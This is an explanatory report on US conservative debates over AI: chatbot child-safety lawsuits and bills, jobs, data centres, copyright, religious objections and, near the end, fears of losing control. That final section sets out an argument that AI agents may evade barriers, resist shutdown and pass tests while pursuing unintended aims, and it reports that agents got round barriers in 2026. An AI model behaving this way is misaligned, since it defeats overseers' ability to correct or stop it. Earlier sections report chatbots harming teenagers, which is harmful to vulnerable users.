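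Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, writing that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. The company settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court will rule on those claims. The Raines' case against OpenAI was still pending in September 2026. OpenAI blames misuse of its product and has listed Section 230 among its defences.

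The number of lawsuits over harm from chatbots is growing. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (KERA News, 2026) reports that NPR found at least 75, many of them involving children. One concerns an adult, Jonathan Gavalas, whose family sued Google in March 2026 over his relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Google responded that "AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line.

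The saved conversations are unusually good evidence of what the chatbots wrote. They can't show what would have happened without the chatbots, because suicide seldom has a single cause and some of these teenagers were already in distress. A court can still find a company liable if its product made things worse.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and the Judiciary Committee approved a narrower version 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The original bill would have required age checks for every chatbot and made it a crime to offer one that posed a risk of sexual conversation with minors.

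The version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) that went to the full Senate defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The chatbot must also keep expressing affection, take part in conversations in which the user makes emotional disclosures, or both have a lasting persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

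The bill would require anyone using an AI companion to have an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze existing accounts and restore each one only after establishing that its owner was an adult. Users could prove their age with a government identity document, or with age information that a bank, app store or phone's operating system had already taken from such a document, but not by typing in a birth date. Companies would have to repeat the check periodically and keep minors out, even if their parents approved.

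The bill would also require every chatbot to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is not human, and would bar chatbots from posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. It would be a crime for a company to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes it to them erotically, or one that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-injury or violence. The maximum fine would be $250,000 per offence. The attorney general could seek civil penalties of the same size for breaches of the age and disclosure rules, and state attorneys general could seek court orders. The bill doesn't give parents a right to sue, and it leaves in place any state law that protects users at least as well.

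Of the chatbots involved in the two best-known deaths, Setzer's was a fictional character and clearly fits these definitions. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT does not simulate a relationship, though his parents would say that it did. If OpenAI won that argument, it would not have to check ages, and prosecutors would have to show that the company knew or recklessly ignored what ChatGPT was doing to minors. EFF, a civil liberties group that is not conservative, warned that the original definition would cover ChatGPT. The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* reports that the group considers the revised bill narrower but still unclear.

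The bill has been on the Senate calendar since 11 May 2026 without a floor vote. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced the House version. After the Senate committee's vote, his office was still trying to get the House Judiciary Committee to take it up.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) for social media. The Senate passed it 91–3 in 2024 (Brooks Pierce, *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum*), but the House did not vote on it, even after Elon Musk endorsed it.

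Its central clause is a duty of care, which would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing their features to prevent certain harms to minors. Other clauses would let children and parents turn off endless scrolling and automatic video play, opt out of algorithmic recommendations and use stronger privacy settings. These duties would apply when a platform knows that a user is a minor, or when the circumstances make it obvious. The Senate bill would not require platforms to check ages, but it would order a federal study of whether phones and operating systems could do so.

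In March 2026 Republicans on the House commerce committee removed the duty of care from the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill*. Their version requires platforms to have reasonable policies for dealing with specified harms. It became part of a larger package, the KIDS Act, which the House passed by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) describes the deal behind it. Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

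The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA on 5 August, along with three other bills, and some of the four deal with chatbots. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected. Forty-five state and territorial attorneys general then wrote to Congress to support the Senate version. WGMD's *Attorney General Brown Joins Bipartisan Effort* lists Utah's among them, but not those of Texas or Florida. At the end of November Blumenthal still hoped to attach KOSA to another bill, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). If he fails, supporters must start again in January with a Democratic majority and without Blackburn, who will be governor of Tennessee.

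KOSA might do less about chatbots than its supporters expect. It was written mainly for services where people post and message one another, so it fits a chatbot inside Instagram better than one on its own website.

### App stores and state laws

Some Republicans would check ages once, in the app store, rather than in each app. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, co-sponsors a bill that would make stores send apps an "age signal" and let parents block their children's downloads. A House subcommittee approved it in December 2025, but the commerce committee left it out of the KIDS Act, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Houchin also wants to ban social media accounts for children under 16. An app-store check is simple for parents, but a teenager can avoid it by opening a chatbot in a web browser.

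Utah passed the first such state law in March 2025. It requires app stores to verify users' ages, link each minor's account to a parent and get the parent's consent before a download. Its main duties were due to begin in May 2026. Texas passed a similar law, but federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025, about a week before it was to take effect. He compared it to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission before selling a child a book. Texas appealed the ruling.

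Texas also has a broader AI law, in force since January 2026, that forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm. Intention is much harder to prove than recklessness, the standard in the GUARD Act, because companies rarely set out to harm their users. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won that office in November. Since 2025, Utah has required mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and has restricted what their makers do with users' health information.

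A 2024 Florida law bars children under 14 from having social media accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. In November 2025 a federal appeals court let the state enforce it while a legal challenge continues. DeSantis then proposed requiring a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot. The state Senate passed a bill with that requirement in 2026, but the House did not take it up in the regular session.

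State laws can also protect the industry. Colorado's new chatbot law exempts 12 categories of product, which critics say could include ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died after using Character.AI, told NPR that the bill's Republican co-sponsor said a technology lobbyist had asked him to sponsor it. Another Republican legislator said Google had offered them the bill. A Democratic sponsor, Sean Camacho, defended the exemptions as necessary for ordinary commercial uses of AI. Child-safety conservatives who fear regulatory capture have more reason to examine the bill's exemptions than its name.

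### The groups behind the bills

The Institute for Family Studies was working on social media before chatbots became popular. In 2022 its scholars and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a religious conservative think tank, published *Protecting Teens from Big Tech*. The paper proposed that states verify ages, require parental consent, give parents full access to their children's accounts, shut the platforms to minors at night and let parents sue. Utah adopted several of these ideas in 2023. Clare Morell, who co-wrote the paper, appeared with Michael Toscano on a panel about technology and the family at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*.

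The Heritage Foundation, the largest conservative think tank in Washington, has also supported age verification. Its technology analyst Daniel Cochrane told The Daily Signal that the dispute over AI is about "what it means to flourish as a human being", an argument that leads into wider religious objections. The American Principles Project, which works more on campaigns than research, describes itself as a National Rifle Association for families. It helped persuade states to require age checks on pornography sites. These groups have a particular grievance against the tech right because Andreessen's firm was a major backer of Character.AI. Katherine Boyle, who proposed the "tech–family alliance", is a partner at the firm.

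Blackburn has tried to put their demands into a single federal law, the Trump America AI Act, which she says the president asked her to write. She says it will protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". The draft she released in March 2026 includes KOSA, puts a duty of care on AI developers and would end Section 230. Ending Section 230 would settle whether it covers chatbots, but it would also expose every website that hosts other people's comments to lawsuits. Tim Estes thinks the whole Trump coalition apart from technology donors could support the bill. However, business Republicans who want light regulation are unlikely to accept a general duty of care. Blackburn said technology companies contact her to object "every single day". Congress has not voted on the bill, and it will need a new sponsor in January.

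### What the research can show

Hawley's most-used figure, that more than 70 per cent of American children use these products, appears to come from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a 2025 report by Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families. The group surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 that spring. It found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once, 52 per cent did so at least a few times a month and 13 per cent did so daily. About a third had used one for friendship, emotional support or other social purposes. The survey did not cover younger children, and its 72 per cent includes teenagers who tried a companion only once. Because it questioned them only once, it also cannot show whether companions make teenagers lonely or whether lonely teenagers are more likely to use them.

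The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that many conservatives dislike for its work on misinformation, tested what ChatGPT would tell a child. For *Fake Friend* (2025), its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the prompts repeatedly to the underlying model and judged 53 per cent of the 1,200 responses harmful. This is good evidence that the safeguards were weak at the time, but the researchers decided for themselves what counted as harmful, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. The study also didn't measure how often real children ask such questions or act on the answers.

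A third study points the other way. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, and 93 per cent of those considered the advice helpful. Some respondents were adults, though, and people can find bad advice helpful. A ban on companions might take away something useful from young people who have nobody else to ask, but the survey doesn't show how many of the chatbot users would otherwise have talked to a person.

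None of these studies followed the same children over time, which researchers would have to do to measure harm, and chatbots would change before such a study finished. The evidence supports the claims that teenagers use chatbots widely and that the safeguards have sometimes failed badly. It does not yet show the general harm to children that Hawley's language suggests. Legislators don't need evidence of general harm to justify banning chatbots that encourage a child to commit suicide, but they do need something like it to justify barring every minor from companion chatbots.

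### Speech, privacy and parents

Libertarian conservatives worry first about speech. Rand Paul, one of three senators who voted against KOSA in 2024, argued that a duty to prevent anxiety or depression would push platforms to remove lawful discussion of subjects that upset teenagers, such as climate change, and that a hostile administration could use the duty against pro-life views. Supporters reply that the duty concerns design features such as endless scrolling, not opinions. But a recommendation system is a design feature whose output is speech, and a cautious company might stop recommending anything controversial. Mike Lee of Utah also voted against KOSA but co-sponsors the GUARD Act, perhaps because a ban on one product gives officials less room to target opinions they dislike.

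Their second objection is privacy, because a company must check adults' ages too in order to keep minors out. Shoshana Weissmann of the R Street Institute has long argued that no method of verifying ages online is both accurate and private. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had taken identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them in disputes about their age. Techdirt, a technology site that isn't conservative, argues that even the KIDS Act, whose KOSA section disclaims any requirement to verify ages, would lead cautious companies to check everyone. Provisions in the GUARD Act meant to meet this objection would limit how much data companies could collect and how long they could keep it, and would bar contractors tied to hostile countries such as China. Using age information from a phone or bank would also spare users from sending identity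 documents to a chatbot company, though the phone's maker would still hold that information.

The Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025. A Texas law required websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of the sites' material was sexual and harmful to minors. The court upheld the law by 6 votes to 3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, so Texas had to show that the law advanced an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have required the state to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

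The ruling helps the GUARD Act's clause on sexual conversations most, because minors have no constitutional right to that material. It helps the ban on companions less, since a conversation with a fictional character need not be obscene. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that states cannot create new categories of speech to keep from children. Supporters of the GUARD Act could cite Judge Conway's doubt that a chatbot's output is speech at all, but hers was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. Justice Thomas dissented in *Brown*, arguing that nobody has a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. His argument would support a law requiring parental consent, but not a ban that applies even when parents approve.

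This is also the main objection from conservatives who want parents to decide. Cruz voted for the GUARD Act in committee but said it needed more work, and that week he had introduced a rival bill based on parent-managed family accounts. John Curtis of Utah and Jon Husted of Ohio, both Republicans, have since introduced chatbot bills with Democrats that also rely partly on parents (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026; News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), writing for a technology think tank that is not conservative, also prefers parental controls. She warns lawmakers against copying age checks and bans from social media policy, where she considers them ineffective.

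Hawley replies that the parents who came to the Senate were "all engaged parents". Adam Raine's father read his son's conversations only after Adam died. Controls that alert a parent when a child talks about suicide might have helped, but only if the child used an account the parent had set up. A teenager can easily open another account unless somebody checks ages.

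## Why do populist and religious conservatives distrust the AI industry?

Hawley's attack on chatbots is part of a wider quarrel with the companies that make them. At the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on 4 September 2025, he also accused the industry of destroying jobs, gathering power and stealing writers' work, and he gave a religious reason for resisting it. He mentioned data centres only as places where displaced workers might end up sweeping floors, but a year later data centres were the complaint that most worried Republican candidates.

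### Jobs

Populists compare AI with the loss of American factory work. Leaders of both parties promised that freer trade would enrich the country and that retraining would take care of the workers it displaced. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson called what followed the "China shock", and with two colleagues they later estimated that Chinese imports cost the United States between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011, with the worst losses in particular towns. Fortune (2026) reported that Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, admitted on stage with Amodei that the retraining promised after the North American trade deal of the 1990s "didn't work". The White House's AI Action Plan again offers retraining to displaced workers.

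Free-market conservatives dispute the history of the China shock. The Civitas Institute, a think tank at the University of Texas at Austin, argues from census data that factory jobs disappeared no faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 than before. But a steady national rate can hide sudden losses in the towns that competed directly with Chinese imports, and the China-shock research measured those towns.

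The comparison with trade is also weak because trade hit factory workers, while chatbots are best at office work, which is concentrated in cities and among graduates. The closest parallel to factory workers in Hawley's speech was drivers. He counted 3.5 million truckers and predicted that self-driving vehicles would put them out of work "near instantly", along with Uber, taxi and delivery drivers. He wanted the law to reserve most jobs for people, including driving, entering into contracts and giving critical medical advice. In June 2026 he told the Teamsters, the truckers' union, that Congress should bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

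Supporters of self-driving vehicles reply that the technology will improve safety and that the trucking industry is short of drivers. Crashes involving large trucks kill more than 5,000 Americans a year, so if self-driving trucks prove safer, a ban would protect drivers' jobs but lead to more deaths. Pethokoukis's newsletter, Faster, Please!, dismissed Hawley's speech as "thoroughly Down Wing", its term for hostility to growth and technology.

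Hawley also cited a chief executive's forecast, made by Amodei that May, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within five years. The measured losses are much smaller. KCUR (2025) reported that by October 2025 employers had blamed AI for roughly 48,000 of that year's layoffs, according to a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That is about 4 per cent of the 1.1 million cuts the firm had recorded, and American employers lay off around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count also relies on employers' own explanations, which may overstate AI's role because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to falling sales.

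Yale University's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared. A year later economists still saw no major displacement, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The populists' best evidence concerns young workers in exposed occupations, the group Bannon worries about. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones. In August 2025 they reported that employment in the most exposed group had fallen 13 per cent relative to the other, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts the gap at 19 per cent. High interest rates and the end of a hiring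 boom in technology hit some of the same jobs, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap AI caused.

Hawley has sought better data on AI's effects on jobs as well as bans. With the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, he introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) explains that covered employers would report each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. In March 2026 the two senators led a letter asking federal statisticians to add questions about AI to their regular surveys, and conceded that existing reports gave "an uncertain picture", according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*. A bill from Jim Banks would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).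 These measures would not prevent layoffs, but they would give Congress earlier warning than it had in the 2000s, provided that employers can tell which cuts AI caused and admit it.

### Concentrated power

Bannon calls the system he fears "technofeudalism", by which he means rule by a few technology billionaires. The word was already in use on the left, where the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis argued that online platforms collect rent from everyone who sells or works through them, as medieval lords did from those who farmed their land. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* quotes Bannon as saying that Musk's ideology "is taking us back a millennium to feudalism". He also claimed that the technology executives who had joined the Republicans were "all lefties".

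Some of this distrust goes back to January 2021, when Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts after his supporters attacked the Capitol. Within days, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. For many on the right, this showed that a handful of companies could silence a president and then shut down an alternative platform. A chatbot gives its maker even more influence, because it answers questions directly and the user may never see another source.

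Populists therefore want to break up or restrain the largest companies. Hawley described every recent technological innovation as a transfer of power "from us to them", and he told the Teamsters that Amazon was the country's biggest monopolist. In 2021 he proposed banning all acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion. More moderate conservatives want something similar. The Washington Examiner's *AI must serve human flourishing* argues that AI policy should put competition first and should not help dominant firms manipulate prices.

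Pro-business conservatives answer that markets have already corrected much of this. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and reinstated Trump's account. In 2025 Meta, X and YouTube each paid to settle lawsuits that Trump had brought over his suspensions. AI has also weakened Google's search monopoly. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had maintained that monopoly illegally, but in September 2025 he refused to make it sell Chrome, partly because AI companies had become serious rivals. Unlike a medieval serf, who could not leave his lord, a business unhappy with one AI model can usually move to another.

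The populists' argument is stronger when applied to the cloud companies that supply AI developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out much of the computing power that AI companies need, and they also own stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. A customer who switches chatbots may still be paying the same cloud company indirectly. Hawley wants the government to inspect frontier models, but officials with that power could pressure companies to suppress conservative views, as Republicans say Biden's officials did with social media.

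### Data centres

By 2025, 68 per cent of operating data centres were in Republican-leaning states, and 80 per cent of those now planned are too, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). Neighbours complain of noise, lost water, lower property values and higher electricity bills. *Trump touts data centers as Republicans try to pivot* (2026) reported that 63 per cent of Republicans in a March 2026 Gallup poll opposed building a data centre in their area.

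The complaint that data centres raise electricity bills is partly right. A utility that builds power lines or plants for a new data centre often recovers some of the cost from all its customers. On the regional grid that includes Ohio, the independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of reserving generating capacity for 2025–26 to data centres. But a large new customer helps to pay for the existing grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew most in the years to 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. Whether a household pays more depends on how much spare capacity its grid has and how regulators divide the cost.

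Trump's answer, posted on Truth Social on 21 October 2026, is that new and large data centres "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and should pass any surplus to the community or the grid. He also urged companies to pay residents a "dividend", according to Anews' *Trump urges data centers to strike deals with communities, pay dividends* (2026), which traces the idea to a voluntary pledge that the administration launched in March. The "mandate" is a social media post, and Free Press Journal's *'Large Data Centers Should Pay Communities A Dividend'* points out that he did not explain how he would enforce it or which facilities count as large. A company that builds its own gas plant may spare its neighbours higher electricity bills, but they would have to live near a power station.

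In Texas, the Republican governor went from promoting data centres to restricting them in less than a year. In November 2025 Greg Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development" when announcing a $40 billion Google investment, according to Hindustan Times' *Politicians Who Once Championed Data Centers Are Now Bashing Them*. On 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the state's grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Trump called the freeze "a mistake".

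Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and permits resumed the following Monday. One of the first appears to have gone to Musk's SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid connections had not publicly ended by late November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Requests in ERCOT's queue total 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, but the state's chief utility regulator expects much of that demand never to arrive. Hinojosa, who takes office in January, promises a pause until legislators pass stricter laws.

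Other Republicans changed course during the campaign. Vivek Ramaswamy, the party's candidate for governor of Ohio and usually a critic of regulation, promised to halt approvals until the state required data centres to give nearby residents free electricity. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had helped to recruit technology companies, introduced a bill to protect ratepayers and said his position hadn't changed. The committee that elects Senate Republicans called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Most of these men were responding to their opponents' advertisements, so their statements are weaker evidence of conviction than Hawley's years of speeches. But the Senate has also acted on a bill from Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia that would direct federal regulators to protect ratepayers. Senators voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November, according to Crowell & Moring's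 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Defenders of the industry point to what towns gain, and Trump calls the jobs and taxes "enormous". Kern (2026) reports in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* that sales tax revenue in Abilene, Texas, home to one of the largest AI campuses, ran 34 per cent ahead of the previous year through May. Rents there have risen by nearly half. Oracle representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100. The evidence from Abilene, at least, supports the tax claim better than the jobs claim. Free-market conservatives can also ask why a county should stop a farmer from selling land to a willing buyer, while populists put the town's interest ahead of the seller's.

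### Copyright

Much of the text that developers use for training is under copyright, and they copied most of it without asking. Hawley called this "the largest copyright theft in the history of the world" and said models had already absorbed enough copyrighted work to fill the Library of Congress 22 times. He wants people to own specific forms of their data and to be able to sue companies that use it, and in July 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill along those lines. The issue matters most to Republicans from Tennessee, where the music industry is a large employer. In 2024 the state banned using AI to imitate a performer's voice without permission.

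"Theft" is a moral charge, while the legal question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission, especially when the result serves a new purpose and does not replace the original. Two federal judges in California took different views in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, because the model learned from them without reproducing them for readers, but that it could not build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented weak evidence, but he wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing work.

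The industry's allies say that a person may read a library and write a book without paying every author in it. Trump made this argument in July 2025, adding that China would not pay. Chhabria's concern was that AI, unlike a human reader, can produce thousands of imitations in an afternoon. Conservatives who believe in property rights can take either side, since songwriters see copyright as property and many libertarians see it as a government-granted monopoly. In the Anthropic case, the charge of theft fits the pirated copies well but the training much less.

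### The religious case

Hawley opened his 2025 speech with Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He reads the story as Christians read Genesis, as a lesson that human beings are creatures whose limits are part of their dignity, and that trying to escape those limits ends in pride and domination. He sees the same ambition in transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the ordinary limits of the mind. Its best-known early advocate, the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took the word "few" as an admission that an elite would transcend human limits and leave everyone else behind. WORLD, an evangelical magazine, noted that many speakers at the conference attacked transhumanism.

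Work is central to this argument. In Genesis, God puts Adam in the garden to tend it before the Fall, so Christians traditionally see work as part of people's purpose, not only as a punishment or a way to earn money.

Catholics have developed the religious argument for caution about AI furthest. In 1891 Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum* defended workers' right to a living wage and to form unions, and in 1981 John Paul II taught that work exists for the person and not the person for work. A Vatican document from January 2025 held that AI is a product of human intelligence and not another form of it, because human understanding involves a body, relationships and a desire for truth. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken Leo XIII's name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution, with new threats to "human dignity, justice and labour".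 His 2026 encyclical (a letter setting out church teaching), *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), warns of the dangers of AI and of technology more generally. The American Conservative reported that AI-wary conservatives received it well.

Evangelicals tend to start from the belief that people are made in the image of God and that no machine can be. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. It denies that a person's worth depends on economic contribution and says people should not use AI as a reason to move towards lives of pure leisure. In 2023 the convention passed a resolution calling on government and industry to develop and regulate AI with great care. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel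 Rodriguez, both friendly to Trump, wrote to him supporting AI that cures disease and opposing autonomous machines smarter than people, which nobody knows how to control.

A Christian who likes AI can reply that medicine also fights frailty and death, and that churches built hospitals. Most AI products have nothing to do with immortality. Hawley anticipates this by claiming that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". He is judging AI by its effects, so his religious argument depends on his predictions about jobs and power. He also warns of a caste of genetically modified people ruling over the rest, which AI alone would not produce.

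### Where the critics differ

If AI took most jobs and the companies paid everyone a generous income, a secular populist who objects that a few people take all the gains would have little left to complain about except the companies' power. The Catholics and evangelicals described above would still object, because people would have lost work that God meant them to do. Bannon, who is a Catholic, combines the two arguments. He complains about wages, and also says that Musk wants to replace "Homo sapiens 1.0" with an enhanced version. That fear is partly why he campaigns against superintelligence.

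Catholics and evangelicals differ more over who should act. Catholic teaching addresses all nations and gives governments and unions a duty to protect workers. In his 2024 World Day of Peace message, Pope Francis asked for a binding international treaty on AI, which is close to the global governance that Vance attacked. Moore and Rodriguez trusted American leadership and wanted Trump both to win the AI race and to set limits. The Southern Baptist resolution has no authority over local churches or Congress, and it leaves the choice of policy to officials. Hawley, an evangelical, uses the older language of the Puritans. At a gala in June 2026 he told Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant", according to his Senate office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). By covenant he meant a nation's shared promise to God to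 live by justice.

### Do they have a programme?

The American Conservative argues that the critics lack "a clear or coherent positive vision", and that this will hurt them even if voters share their worries. Hawley does propose policies. Besides reserved jobs, data rights and inspections, he wants standards to protect children and freedom for states to regulate. But most of these policies are limits, and they offer little guidance on what a truck driver's son should do for a living.

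Brad Littlejohn, who worked at American Compass, a think tank that wants conservatives to put workers ahead of markets, gives the fullest answer. In *A fundamental split among Trump supporters*, he argues that new technology should serve the stability of the family, and he rejects the choice between loving and hating innovation. His *An America First agenda for AI?* compares AI with nuclear energy. He writes that Washington kept private nuclear power under fairly tight control but lets companies spread AI through the economy in a rush for profit. He thinks an America First policy would put national interests above the market. *Fighting for a Better Future* explains the agenda of the Alliance for a Better Future, which he advises. It has three "pillars", the first of which is protecting the family.

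The goal of family stability could settle some questions, such as whether companies may sell companion chatbots to children, but it gives less guidance on harder ones. A cheaper house built with AI-designed parts helps one family and may take away another's income. American Compass has done more work on that problem. Its essay *Two Cheers for Automation* compares a factory that automates half the steps in making 10,000 widgets with one that trains its workers to go twice as fast. The first sounds as if it will cut half its jobs and the second as if it will make 20,000 widgets, but the productivity gain is the same. The essay therefore focuses on who captures that gain. Other pieces in the American Compass collection propose stronger worker bargaining and worker ownership of the machines. Owning part of a company might protect displaced workers' incomes, but it would not give them the vocation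 that Hawley and the churches want.

The critics also share their vocabulary with conservatives who favor AI development. The America First Policy Institute's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (2026) promises abundance, AI that helps workers, and more authority for parents than for platforms. It quotes Trump's January 2025 order, which names "human flourishing" as a purpose of American dominance in AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Technology and the Human Person* (2026) warns policymakers against the temptation to propose "something—anything". Conservatives who use the same words can still vote differently on a ban on driverless trucks.

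Hawley's most successful measure for workers, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, would stop employers from dragging out negotiations with a new union. He wrote it with the New Jersey Democrat Cory Booker and others, and the Republican-controlled House passed it in June 2026. The bill is not about AI, but if it became law, new unions would reach the bargaining table sooner and could ask for limits on AI.

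## Which conservatives believe AI could escape human control, and what do they propose?

Some conservatives, though fewer than complain about jobs, copyright and electricity bills, fear that companies will build AI nobody can control. Bannon, his associate Joe Allen and the broadcaster Glenn Beck are among the best known. Few elected Republicans say they expect this, but several, including Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, think it plausible enough that the government should prepare for it. Hawley, who has pushed as hard as any Republican for legislation, says he does not know whether AI threatens humanity.

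### The argument, step by step

People who fear loss of control usually reason like this:

1. Developers train a frontier model. They do not write its behaviour line by line. Training strengthens whatever internal patterns produce good scores, and those patterns may match what the developers wanted or only look the same in the situations they tested.
2. Companies now run these models as agents. A person gives an agent a goal, and it takes many steps towards that goal without asking anyone.
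3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more access, more computing power and no interruptions. An agent may therefore get round a barrier, or keep people from switching it off, without malice or any wish to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.
4. AI companies use their models to write code and help build the next models. If each generation speeds up work on the next, AI's abilities could grow faster than people can test them.
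5. A system much more capable than its overseers could pass their tests and still pursue an aim they never intended. By the time they noticed, they might have no way to correct or stop it.

Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) traces modern versions of the fourth step to a 1993 paper by the mathematician Vernor Vinge, who predicted that by 2030 people would be able to build a machine smarter than themselves. Many writers call the moment when such a machine starts to improve itself the singularity.

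A reader can accept the first three steps and reject the last two. AI agents already get round barriers, as they did in the summer of 2026. Rapid self-improvement is much less certain, because writing code faster doesn't produce chips, power stations or the results of month-long experiments any sooner. The fifth step depends on supervision falling behind. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants audits of all frontier developers, says it is already getting harder to understand why models do what they do, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but engineers may still find better ways to monitor them. Evan Hubinger estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is one researcher's judgement of how the steps combine, and nobody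 has a way to measure the risk.

### From War Room to the Pro-Human Assembly

On the populist right, the argument took a religious form. Allen covers transhumanism for Bannon's *War Room*, and Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's 2023 book, *Dark Aeon*. Allen, who calls himself a heterodox Christian, told Woolf that AI developers are trying to copy the human mind and then make something greater, "a de facto God". He considers this blasphemous and thinks it should disturb atheists too.

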